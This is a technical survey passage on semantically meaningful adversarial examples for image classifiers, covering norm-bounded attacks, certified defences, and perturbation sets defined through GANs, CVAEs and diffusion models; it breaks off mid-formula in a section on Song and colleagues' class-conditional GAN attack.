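# Using GANs and diffusion models to define semantically meaningful adversarial perturbations

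## Adversarial examples, norm limits and generative models

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model err even though the correct answer is clear to people. The standard case involves image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label. For example, someone alters a photograph of a cat so slightly that no viewer would notice, and the classifier labels it "dog". Researchers study such inputs because an attacker might use them, and because they show how a model behaves in the worst case.

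To test adversarial robustness, the tester must define which altered versions of an input are allowed. These versions form the input's perturbation set. The usual rule limits the size of the pixel change. A newer approach defines the set with a generative model, a program that turns random numbers into realistic images. This allows changes of lighting, pose, weather or background that would exceed any small pixel limit.

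### The norm-bounded set

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its label and $f$ the classifier. A norm is a fixed measure of how large a change is. The most common one, $\ell_\infty$, takes the largest change to any pixel value; $\ell_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, and $\ell_0$ counts the changed pixels. With a limit $r$, the norm-bounded perturbation set is

$$S(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le r\}.$$

A common $\ell_\infty$ limit for colour photographs is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale for pixel values. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) used this limit for the norm-bounded attacks in its comparison. A small limit is practical because, if the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, $x'$ keeps the label $y$ without anyone having to look at it.

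Attacking then becomes an optimisation problem, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that most later work uses. The attacker wants the point in $S(x)$ with the highest loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for it in small steps:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{S(x)}\!\left(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}),y)\right).$$

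Each round computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and uses its sign to move every pixel up or down by a step $\eta$. If the result is outside the allowed set, the projection $\Pi$ replaces it with the nearest allowed image. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore treat PGD as about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients, though they could not rule out rare points with a much higher loss.

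Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. The aim is a classifier that minimises the average worst-case loss,

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(f(x'),y)\Big],$$

and in practice PGD finds a bad $x'$ for each training image before every update. In 2017 this gave a network that kept 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and one that kept over 89% on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

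A failed attack proves nothing about inputs the attacker never tried. Certified defences account for every input in $S(x)$ by computing an upper bound on the loss over the whole set. If the bound is low enough to guarantee that the correct label ranks first, no image in the set can change the prediction, and that proof is the certificate. It applies only to images in $S(x)$, so its value depends on which images the set includes.

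### Pixel distance and meaning

The set leaves out many ordinary changes to an image. Brightening a photograph by a tenth of the full range raises every pixel value by about 25 steps, three times the usual limit, and hardly any viewer would mind. Turning the camera a few degrees can change individual pixel values much more. A model can have a certificate for every test image and still misclassify all the images changed in these ways.

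Raising the limit enough to include such images also includes others whose true label has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured this on MNIST. For each of 100 images, they took the closest image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as an $\ell_\infty$ limit allowed. Forty people labelled the results. With pixel values from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 21 of the 100 images at a limit of 0.3, and for 37 at a limit of 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand within the 0.4 limit, which changed the human label for 88% of them.

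The team then tested a model that another group had certified at the same limit for 87% of the MNIST test digits. It agreed with the human labellers on 12% of the hand-edited images. The proof was valid, and the model kept the original label for every image within the limit, but that label was no longer right for some of those images. Among the networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with PGD, those trained against larger limits agreed with people less often on such images.

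The mismatch is easy to show with digits, because a few strokes separate a 3 from a 5 and the limit of 0.3 is nearly ten times 8/255. It also exists for photographs. The same researchers replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then made a second version by adding invisible random noise of equal $\ell_2$ size to the original. A classifier should react to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but no $\ell_2$ limit can allow one and exclude the other. At the usual limit of 8/255, the changes it leaves out are probably the larger problem for photographs.

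Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the original classification task. With such a distance, anyone could label a new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. A simple formula will therefore not work. The same argument applies to a generative model, but the model replaces the formula with what it has learned from a large number of real images, and it makes errors of its own.

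### How generative models make images

All the models below start from a latent code, a vector $z$ usually drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. Nearby codes tend to produce similar images, which makes the space of codes worth searching.

**GANs.** A generative adversarial network consists of a generator $g$, which maps $z$ to an image, and a discriminator $d$, which gives any image a score. Engineers train the two against each other. In the version that Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used, the objective is

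$$\min_g\max_d\;\mathbb{E}_z[d(g(z))]-\mathbb{E}_x[d(x)],$$

plus a penalty that keeps $d$ from changing too abruptly. Updates to the discriminator push scores up for generated images and down for real ones; updates to the generator bring its own scores back down, which it can only do by producing images closer to the real ones. A class-conditional GAN also takes a label as input, $g(z,y)$. Its training includes an auxiliary classifier, and the generator pays a cost when that classifier does not find the requested class in the output. One pass through the network gives an image, so GANs are fast. They can also fail to produce whole regions of the data, and they have no built-in way to find the code of a given photograph.

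**CVAEs.** A conditional variational autoencoder has an encoder as well. Given an image $x$ and a condition $c$, which may be a label or another image, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian $q(z\mid x,c)$ over latent codes. The decoder takes a code from that Gaussian, together with $c$, and rebuilds $x$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x,c)}[\log p(x\mid z,c)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,c)\,\|\,p(z\mid c)\big).$$

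The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's Gaussian lies from the prior, a simple reference distribution $p(z\mid c)$. Subtracting it keeps the codes of real images in the region where samples from the prior fall. To make a new image, one draws $z$ from the prior and runs the decoder. CVAE images are often blurrier than GAN images, but the codes are easier to work with because a ball around the centre of the prior contains the codes of typical outputs, and the encoder supplies a code for any real image directly.

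**Diffusion models.** These start from pure noise and remove it a little at a time. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version, DDPM, on which most later systems build. A fixed forward process adds Gaussian noise to a real image $x_0$ over $T$ steps:

$$q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=\mathcal{N}\big(\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\;\beta_t I\big).$$

Here $\beta_t$ sets how much noise step $t$ adds. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and let $\beta_t$ rise from 0.0001 to 0.02, after which almost nothing of the image remains. With $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t=\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$, one can jump to any step directly:

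$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

Training picks an image, a step and some noise, and adjusts a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ to predict the noise from the noisy image, with the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$ as the loss. Generation runs the other way. It starts from random $x_T$ and repeats the denoising step

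$$x_{t-1}=\frac{x_t-\omega_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\sigma_t\,\xi,\qquad \omega_t=\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ its size. The part before $\sigma_t\xi$ is the mean $\mu_\theta(x_t,t)$ of the step, which guidance will later shift.

Fresh noise at each step means that the same $x_T$ can lead to different images, and a thousand network passes per image is slow. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, put the time to draw 50,000 tiny images at about 20 hours for DDPM and under a minute for a GAN on the same graphics card. Their alternative, DDIM, reuses the trained network but sets the added noise to zero. Each step first estimates the clean image,

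$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

and then moves to the next, lower noise level:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

(The DDIM paper writes $\alpha_t$ for the quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ here.) DDIM can skip most of the steps and ran 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM. Its sampling is also deterministic, which matters at least as much as speed for adversarial testing. The starting noise $x_T$ fixes the final image, so it works as a latent code, and one can run the steps approximately backwards to find the noise that reproduces a real photograph.

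Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced the computation further by running diffusion on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. A pretrained autoencoder compresses the image to a smaller array $z=E(x)$, and its decoder expands the array back into an image, $\tilde x=D(z)$. The diffusion model adds and removes noise only in $z$, and $D$ runs once at the end. They also added cross-attention layers, which feed a text description into the denoising network at every step. Many attacks on large photographs build on models of this type.

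### Guidance

A diffusion model needs some way to produce an image of a requested class. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a separate classifier $p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$ and shifted the mean of every denoising step along its gradient:

$$\hat\mu_\theta(x_t,t)=\mu_\theta(x_t,t)+s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t).$$

In classifier guidance, the classifier must work on partly noised images, so it is trained on images noised by the forward process, as described in *Generative Models* (2026). The scale $s$ controls the strength of the guidance, and a larger value gives cleaner but less varied images.

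Classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, needs no second network. During training the label sometimes gives way to an empty symbol $\varnothing$, so that one network can predict noise with or without a condition. Generation then exaggerates the difference between its two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid y)=\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)+w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big).$$

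At $w=1$ this is the ordinary conditional prediction, and higher values increase the label's influence. Some papers instead write $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid y)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)$, which makes their $w$ smaller by one. Dai and colleagues use both forms in one paper.

Ho and Salimans had a further reason to avoid the classifier. Following its gradient at every step closely resembles a gradient-based adversarial attack, and might raise the classifier's confidence without improving the image. The same method could be used to create adversarial examples deliberately.

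### Dropping the limit

In the earliest attempts to go beyond pixel limits, researchers specified the changes by hand. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that people name objects by shape more than by colour. They converted CIFAR-10 images to a format that separates hue, saturation (colourfulness) and brightness, then shifted hue by one random amount and saturation by another across all pixels, leaving brightness unchanged. With up to 1,000 tries per image, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. An adversarially trained network from Mądry's group did hardly better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%, so robustness inside the norm-bounded set did not carry over to colour. Training on colour-shifted images raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1%, but this shows only that a network can adapt to a search over two numbers when it has been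 trained on the same kind of shift. Hosseini and Poovendran judged by eye that the objects stayed recognisable and ran no human study.

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, found those images unrealistic, and the method behind them reached a chosen wrong label only 1.2% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Their own attack uses a fixed network that colours grey photographs. The network accepts colour hints at chosen points, and the attack adjusts the hints and their positions until the classifier under test returns the target label. They took the starting hints from regions where the colouring network was most certain, so that roads would stay grey but umbrellas could change. A second attack borrows texture from a similar image of the target class. Both attacks reached the target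 label in about 98% to 100% of attempts.

Workers saw an altered image beside its original for three seconds and picked the one that looked realistic. They chose the altered image in 43% to 48% of trials for colour changes and 41% to 43% for texture changes, depending on the settings. A score of 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. The workers were not asked what the pictures showed.

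Colour and texture are only two kinds of change, and researchers had to think of each one. In 2018 two groups proposed dropping the limit on changes altogether. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with a deliberately easy task, telling birds from bicycles. Defenders would submit a classifier that could abstain, but it had to label at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly. Attackers would have full access to its code and weights and could submit any image. At least three people would label each image. An attacker would break the defence with a single image that they unanimously called a bird and the model confidently called a bicycle, or the reverse. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool.

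The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that make small pixel changes and one that searches over rotations and shifts. According to the contest's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* repository, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence with a perfect score in December 2019. A status note, which Ecosyste.ms dates to April 2020, says the organisers were checking that entry and preparing the full contest. Good First Issue's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* page dates the last code change to September 2020, and the full contest seems never to have opened.

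*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate competition that ran in 2021. Human referees gave an entry zero for preserving meaning if it changed what the picture showed. The competition set no norm limit, but the winner among 1,559 teams was still a close relative of PGD that adjusts pixels by following gradients (*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, 2022).

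Brown's rules also require a person to judge every image, because the images aren't derived from originals with known labels. In the other 2018 proposal, Song, Kushman and colleagues take the intended label from a class-conditional GAN and search for latent codes that produce images the classifier gets wrong.

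## Defining the allowed images with a generator

A tester who has a generator can define a perturbation set by limiting the latent codes instead of the pixels. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, write the set for an image $x$ as

$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The generator $g$ takes an image and a latent code $z$ and returns a changed version of the image. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies only to the norm of $z$. If $g$ adds snow, a code with a small norm may add a few flakes and one with a large norm may add a storm, but both can change thousands of pixels by far more than 8/255.

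The ordinary norm-bounded set is a special case. Let $z$ have one number for every pixel value, and let $g(z,x)=x+z$. The norm of $z$ is then the size of the pixel change. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) point this out in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* and give other generators that need no training. One rotates the image, and $z$ is the angle. Another replaces the nearly black pixels around an MNIST digit with a colour, so $z$ has three numbers. Nobody has a formula for turning a sunny street into a snowy one, so they train a network for changes like that.

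Existing attacks carry over with little change. The attacker now looks for

$$\max_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(g(z,x)),y\big),$$

and because $f$ and $g$ are both networks, one can treat them as a single network whose input is $z$. PGD then runs on $z$ instead of the pixels. Methods that prove robustness inside a ball can work on the latent ball too. In a blog post on the work, Locus Lab (2020) contrasts this with earlier realistic attacks, which either left the attacker unconstrained or needed people to pick out the reasonable examples.

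A norm-bounded set around $x$ has as many dimensions as the image has pixel values, but it extends only a short distance in any direction. The set of rotations of $x$ is only a curve, because it has a single parameter, the angle. Wong and Kolter's generator for lighting changes uses 256 latent numbers for images with about 70,000 pixel values. Its outputs therefore vary in far fewer dimensions than a norm-bounded set, but they can be far from $x$.

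### A three-pixel example

Suppose an image has three pixels and a linear classifier with weights $(1,-1,0.5)$ computes the score $s(x)=x_1-x_2+0.5\,x_3$. A positive score means "cat". The generator changes only the brightness, $g(z,x)=x+z\,(2,2,2)$, where $z$ is a single number.

Increasing $z$ by 1 adds 2 to every pixel, which changes the score by $2-2+1=1$. With $z$ between $-3$ and $3$, the score can move by up to 3. In a norm-bounded set where no pixel may change by more than 0.1, the most damaging change lowers $x_1$ and $x_3$ and raises $x_2$, which reduces the score by $0.1+0.05+0.1=0.25$. A cat image with a score of 1 keeps a positive score under every change in the norm-bounded set, but dimming it with $z=-2$ lowers the score to $-1$.

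If we now shrink the brightness range to $|z|\le0.1$ and take a cat whose score is only 0.2, brightness can move the score by at most 0.1, so the classifier is right about every image in the generated set. The norm-bounded attack still lowers the score by 0.25, to $-0.05$, and the classifier gets the cat wrong. This reverses the earlier result, even though the classifier is the same.

Neither set contains the other, even with the smaller range. At $z=0.1$ every pixel rises by 0.2, twice the pixel limit. The norm-bounded attack can raise some pixels while lowering others, which the brightness generator cannot do. The brightness set fits inside the norm-bounded set only when $|z|\le0.05$, and a robustness certificate for the norm-bounded set then covers both. Otherwise, robustness on one set does not guarantee robustness on the other.

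### Anchored sets and images made from scratch

Every image in $S(x)$ is a version of $x$ and has the same label. Song and colleagues don't start from an original image. Their allowed images for class $y$ are the outputs $g(z,y)$ of the class-conditional GAN. With a perfect generator, these would be all the images that people would call $y$. Song and colleagues therefore define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image on which the classifier disagrees with human judgement. This definition includes every norm-bounded adversarial example. An attacker can add stickers to an existing stop sign, but can also choose the font and size when making a new one.

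The appropriate type of set depends on what the attacker can do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask whether attackers can choose their starting point. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match have to start from that match, but they can crop the picture or film it off a screen to get past a copyright filter, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. Gilmer and colleagues call this a content-preserving perturbation, and an anchored set describes it well. If an attacker can use any picture of a cat, a set of images made from scratch fits better. Neither attacker gains anything by staying within a small pixel distance.

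With an anchored set, a tester can search the versions of each test image and report the share of images for which the search finds no error. If the classifier was right about $x$ and is wrong about its changed version, the change caused the error. Images made from scratch have no original to compare against, so an image that the classifier gets wrong may simply be hard to classify. Their labels are also less certain, so Song and colleagues had people check them.

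One can also anchor a set to several images of the same thing. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, fit a diffusion model to pictures of one particular corgi and allow new pictures of that dog in other poses and places. They also replace the hard edge of the set with a probability. Their attack draws images $x'$ from

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x')\propto p_{\text{vic}}(x')\,p_{\text{dis}}(x'),$$

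where $p_{\text{vic}}$ is high for images that the victim model puts in the attacker's target class, and $p_{\text{dis}}$ is high for images close to the original. If $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a Gaussian around one image, "close" has its ordinary $\ell_2$ meaning. With the diffusion model it means resembling the dog.

A person still has to choose what counts as close. In *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023), which uses the same product of probabilities for single images, the tester lists transformations that seem to keep the meaning, such as scaling and rotation, and the generative model learns from images changed in those ways. The corgi paper includes a proof that, under a mild condition, spreading $p_{\text{dis}}$ more widely brings it closer to $p_{\text{vic}}$. This helps explain why attacks on a whole concept succeed more often, but a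 wider spread also allows images to drift further from the dog. Because a soft set has no boundary, a certificate has no definite set of images to cover.

### Generator, region and fixed content

Anyone building a generated set has to choose the generator, the region of latent codes and the parts of the image to hold fixed.

The generator may be a formula, a network trained for one kind of change, or a general image model. Robey and colleagues mostly train GAN-based networks on two collections of images, such as street signs in sun and in snow. The collections need not show the same signs. The network takes a sunny image and a random code, and is trained so that its outputs as a whole resemble the snowy collection. A generator could do this while turning one sign into another, so their architecture encodes an image's content separately from its conditions and varies only the code for the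 conditions. Their latent region contains every code made of eight numbers between 0 and 1.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes using only the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model, which takes less compute than running the diffusion as well. The attack adjusts the compressed array and decodes it once. The decoder tends to produce smooth, connected changes rather than pixel noise, but it doesn't restrict the attack to changing the weather rather than the object.

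The same generator can define different tests, depending on the region allowed. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept a generator fixed and either moved the latent code a short distance or switched named attributes of the image on and off. They compared a standard classifier with one that predicts attributes first and derives the label from them. On generated birds, the attribute-based classifier changed its answer more often under both kinds of change, but only the difference with five switched attributes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of those changed answers may have been correct, since a bird with five different attributes may belong to another species. The reference label was the answer both classifiers had given before the change, not a label supplied by a person.

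Holding the right content fixed can preserve the correct answer better than a small $\varepsilon$. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) describes an attack on systems that draw road maps from a car's camera images. The attack finds the latent code from which a diffusion model reproduces a real scene, then searches nearby codes. The model also receives a plan of the road, which keeps the lanes in place. If the lanes moved, the correct map would change too, and a different output would no longer be an error. An extra term in the loss favours changes to shadows and surface texture.

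### Learning the set from pairs

Wong and Kolter learn the generator from pairs $(x,\tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ is a changed version of $x$. They used three main collections:

- **MNIST transformations:** digits rotated by up to 45 degrees either way, scaled by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3 and placed at random in a larger frame.
- **CIFAR-10 corruptions:** the training photographs with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital damage at the highest severity, 600,000 changed images in all.
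- **Lighting:** a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights. No version counts as the original, so they paired the photographs of a scene at random.

The generator is the decoder of a CVAE that rebuilds $\tilde x$ with the original image $x$ as its condition. Since the decoder receives $x$, it has to learn only the change, and Locus Lab reports that this avoids the usual blur. A further network looks at $x$ alone and outputs the mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ of the prior over codes. The perturbation set is

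$$S(x)=\{g(u\,\sigma(x)+\mu(x),\,x):\|u\|_2\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The limit now applies to $u$, the code measured in standard deviations from the prior's mean. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) note in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* that this scales the radius differently for each image and each generator. A radius of 10 may therefore allow much more change with one generator than with another.

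To choose the radius $\varepsilon$, Wong and Kolter encode every pair in a validation set and take the largest distance from the prior's mean. The resulting radii are 14 for the MNIST transformations, 28 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions and 17 for lighting. A single extreme pair can set the radius. On CIFAR-10, three quarters of the encoded corruptions lie within 10.2, just over a third of the full radius. The radius also determines which corruptions the set contains. With a radius of 5, the set includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out frost, fog and snow.

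### Two properties and two theorems

A learned set could miss real changes or include absurd ones, and Wong and Kolter define a property to guard against each. The "necessary subset" property requires a close approximation of each collected change. For a pair $(x,\tilde x)$ and a distance $d$, the set has the property with error $\delta$ if

$$\text{some } x'\in S(x)\text{ satisfies } d(x',\tilde x)\le\delta.$$

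This property alone is too easy to satisfy because, as Locus Lab points out, the set of all possible images has it with zero error.

The "sufficient likelihood" property therefore looks at the whole set. Draw codes from the prior, cut off at the radius $\varepsilon$, and call this distribution $p_\varepsilon$. The set has the property at level $\kappa$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\varepsilon}\big[p(\tilde x\mid z,x)\big]\ge\kappa.$$

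Random members of the set must then give the collected image a reasonable probability on average. Irrelevant images lower that average, but legitimate variety also lowers it, since adding fog to a set of blurs makes each blur less likely.

The theorems connect these properties with CVAE training. Both assume that, for the pair in question, the reconstruction term of the training objective is at least $R$ and the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the prior is at most $\tfrac12\sum_iK_i$, where $K_i$ limits the share of latent dimension $i$. Theorem 1 proves that some code $z$ then satisfies

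$$\left\|\frac{z-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right\|_2\le B\rho+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_iK_i},\qquad \|g(z,x)-\tilde x\|_2^2\le-\frac{2R+m\log2\pi}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, $\rho$ is the radius of a ball that contains a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the probability mass of a standard Gaussian, and $B$ depends on the $K_i$. The left-hand inequality keeps the code within a known radius, and the right-hand one keeps its image close to $\tilde x$.

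The proof treats the decoder's output as the mean of a Gaussian with unit variance. The log-likelihood is then minus half the squared error, plus a constant, so a high $R$ means a low average error over the codes that the encoder proposes for $\tilde x$. The ball holding $1-\alpha$ of the probability must contain at least one code whose error is no more than this average divided by $1-\alpha$, because otherwise the average would be higher. The KL limit then bounds how far this ball can lie from the centre of the prior and how wide it can be. As training approaches the theoretical optimum, the radius bound falls to $\rho$ and the error bound to zero, though Wong and Kolter note that real autoencoders may never reach that optimum.

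Theorem 2 bounds the expected squared error for codes drawn from the prior within radius $\rho$. The bound is the error bound from Theorem 1 multiplied by a constant $H$. A low expected error implies a high likelihood, which gives the second property. But $H$ grows exponentially with the $K_i$ and $\rho$. The measured KL divergences were about 22 for MNIST and 66 to 69 for the other two collections, so the bound is probably far too loose to be numerically useful.

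### Measured errors

The direct measurements are more informative. For each test pair, Wong and Kolter used PGD over the latent codes to find the member of the set closest to $\tilde x$. They also measured the error of random members and used PGD to find a member far from $\tilde x$. The figures below are mean squared differences per pixel value.

| Collection | Closest member found | Average member | Farthest member found |
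|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST transformations | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 corruptions | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

(The paper's appendix seems to have the last two lighting figures under each other's headings. The order here follows its main text.)

In each collection, the average member is about five to eight times as far away as the closest one, so the latent code captures much of what distinguishes one change from another. The MNIST row is not comparable with the others, because its average of 1.03 would be impossible if all pixel values lay between 0 and 1. The MNIST pixels probably have a different scale.

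The generator can learn from little data. Training on only one transformed version of each MNIST digit gave a closest-member error of 0.10, no worse than using fresh transformations throughout training. Conditioning on a clean original helps. When Wong and Kolter instead trained on pairs of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error rose from 0.029 to 0.038. For lighting, the closest-member error rose only from 0.006 to 0.009 when they enlarged the images to 16 times as many pixels.

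They also tried to learn the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ set on MNIST, with a limit of 0.3. A formula defines that set exactly, but the closest members of the learned versions had errors of 0.25 and 0.27, hardly better than the 0.32 of average members. Noise that is independent at every pixel probably has too little structure for a latent code to summarise. Learned generators are worth using for changes such as lighting, where no formula exists and a limited set of numbers can describe most of the change.

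### Coverage and labels

Theorem 1 guarantees that a good code exists for each pair that meets its assumption. Wu and colleagues describe the result more broadly, as a guarantee that data in the learned sets realistically approximate the true change, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats that description. Wu and colleagues also say, more exactly, that a suitable code exists for each real pair. The low test errors show that the sets also cover new images changed in the same ways. For a kind of change missing from the training data, the training objective may be poor, in which case the theorem guarantees little.

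The learned set covers even the collected changes only approximately. If the CIFAR-10 pixels run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.07, or 18 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, which is more than twice the usual norm limit. Locus Lab argues that the worst loss over the learned set is an upper bound on the worst loss over the collected images, but this strictly holds only if the error is zero. Otherwise, a classifier could be right about every generated fog image and still fail on the real one. In practice, the remaining difference is probably less serious than one of the same size chosen by an attacker.

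Neither theorem guarantees that every member of the set keeps its label. Wong and Kolter show why low average error is not enough to guarantee this, using a function with a narrow spike of height $a$ and width $2/a^2$. The spike's area is $1/a$, so as $a$ grows, the average tends to zero while the maximum grows without limit. Similarly, a generator could produce faithful images for nearly all codes and nonsense for a few, and an attack that maximises the classifier's loss may well find those few.

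The farthest-member error also does not establish whether the members keep the label of $x$. A 3 rotated to the left is far, pixel by pixel, from the same 3 rotated to the right, yet both are still a 3, so Wong and Kolter do not treat a large value as a fault. Conversely, a member can be close to $\tilde x$ and still have lost the stroke that made it a 3. The method also assumes that $\tilde x$ itself still has the label of $x$, which is less certain for tiny photographs under the heaviest corruption.

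The lighting experiments show how this can go wrong. At the full radius of 17, attacks on an adversarially trained model began to cast dark shadows that hid the objects. The task was to name the material at each pixel, and a person might also fail in those regions. Wong and Kolter accept the wide radius because they consider a set that is too large generally better than one that misses real attacks. That makes sense for finding possible failures, if people check the images found. The argument is weaker for training, because the model would learn to give the original answer even when shadows hide the evidence for it.

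Wu and colleagues recommend inspecting any image that breaks a proof to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. If it is the generator, the image shows where it needs more training data. A successful proof produces no image to inspect, even if some images in the set no longer match their original label. In that case, the classifier has passed by still giving them that label, as the certified MNIST model did with the digits that Tramèr's team edited by hand.

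## Searching the latent space of a GAN

A GAN has no encoder, so testing a classifier on variations of a particular photograph first requires finding a latent code that reproduces the photograph, a step called inversion.

### Codes near a real image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a separate network for this step. For images, their inverter $I$ minimises

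$$\mathbb{E}_x\|g(I(x))-x\|+\mathbb{E}_z\|z-I(g(z))\|.$$

The left-hand term compares a real image with the generator's reconstruction of it. The right-hand term measures how well the inverter recovers a random code from the image the generator produces from that code. This term keeps the inverter's codes in the region that the generator's training codes came from.

The attack then looks for the closest code that changes the classifier's answer:

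$$x^*=g(z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\min_z\|z-I(x)\|\;\text{ such that }\;f(g(z))\ne f(x).$$

The search samples codes at random and needs no gradients, so it also works on a random forest, which classifies by a vote among decision trees. On MNIST it drew 5,000 codes at a time from a small region around $I(x)$ and widened the region in steps of 0.01 until some image changed the classifier's answer. A second version, which took about a quarter of the time, starts with a wide region and narrows it by repeated halving. Sampling can miss a closer code, so the distance found is an upper limit on the true minimum.

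Zhao and colleagues suggest using this distance to compare classifiers without labelled data. Over 100 test digits, it averaged 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, an early convolutional network with 98.71% accuracy. Across 80 other classifiers, the more accurate ones also tended to require larger changes to fool. But larger changes seem to damage the images. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people thought 88% of the images made to fool the random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those made to fool LeNet. LeNet's average may be higher partly because a different label was reasonable for some of its images.

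The definition of $x^*$ allows the image's true class to change, because it compares the classifier's new answer with its old one, not with the correct one. In photographs of churches and towers, the search made the classifier answer "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings and turning a tree into a tower, and a person might well give the same answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes to the latent code do not change the image's class.

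### Making an image of a chosen class

Song and colleagues need no inversion, because they make their images from scratch. In symbols, their unrestricted adversarial examples for a classifier $f$ are

$$\{x\in\mathcal{O}:o(x)\ne f(x)\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ contains the realistic images, and the oracle $o(x)$ is the label that people give to $x$. People can't label every image a search passes through, so the search uses the label that the class-conditional GAN is conditioned on in place of $o(x)$, and people check only the final images.

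The attacker picks a source class $y_s$, which the image should really show, and a target class $y_t$, which the victim model should wrongly return. The search adjusts the code $z$, a vector of $m$ numbers, to minimise

$$-\log f(y_t\mid g(z,y_s))+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\varepsilon,0\}-\lambda_2\log c(y_s\mid g(z,y_s)).$$

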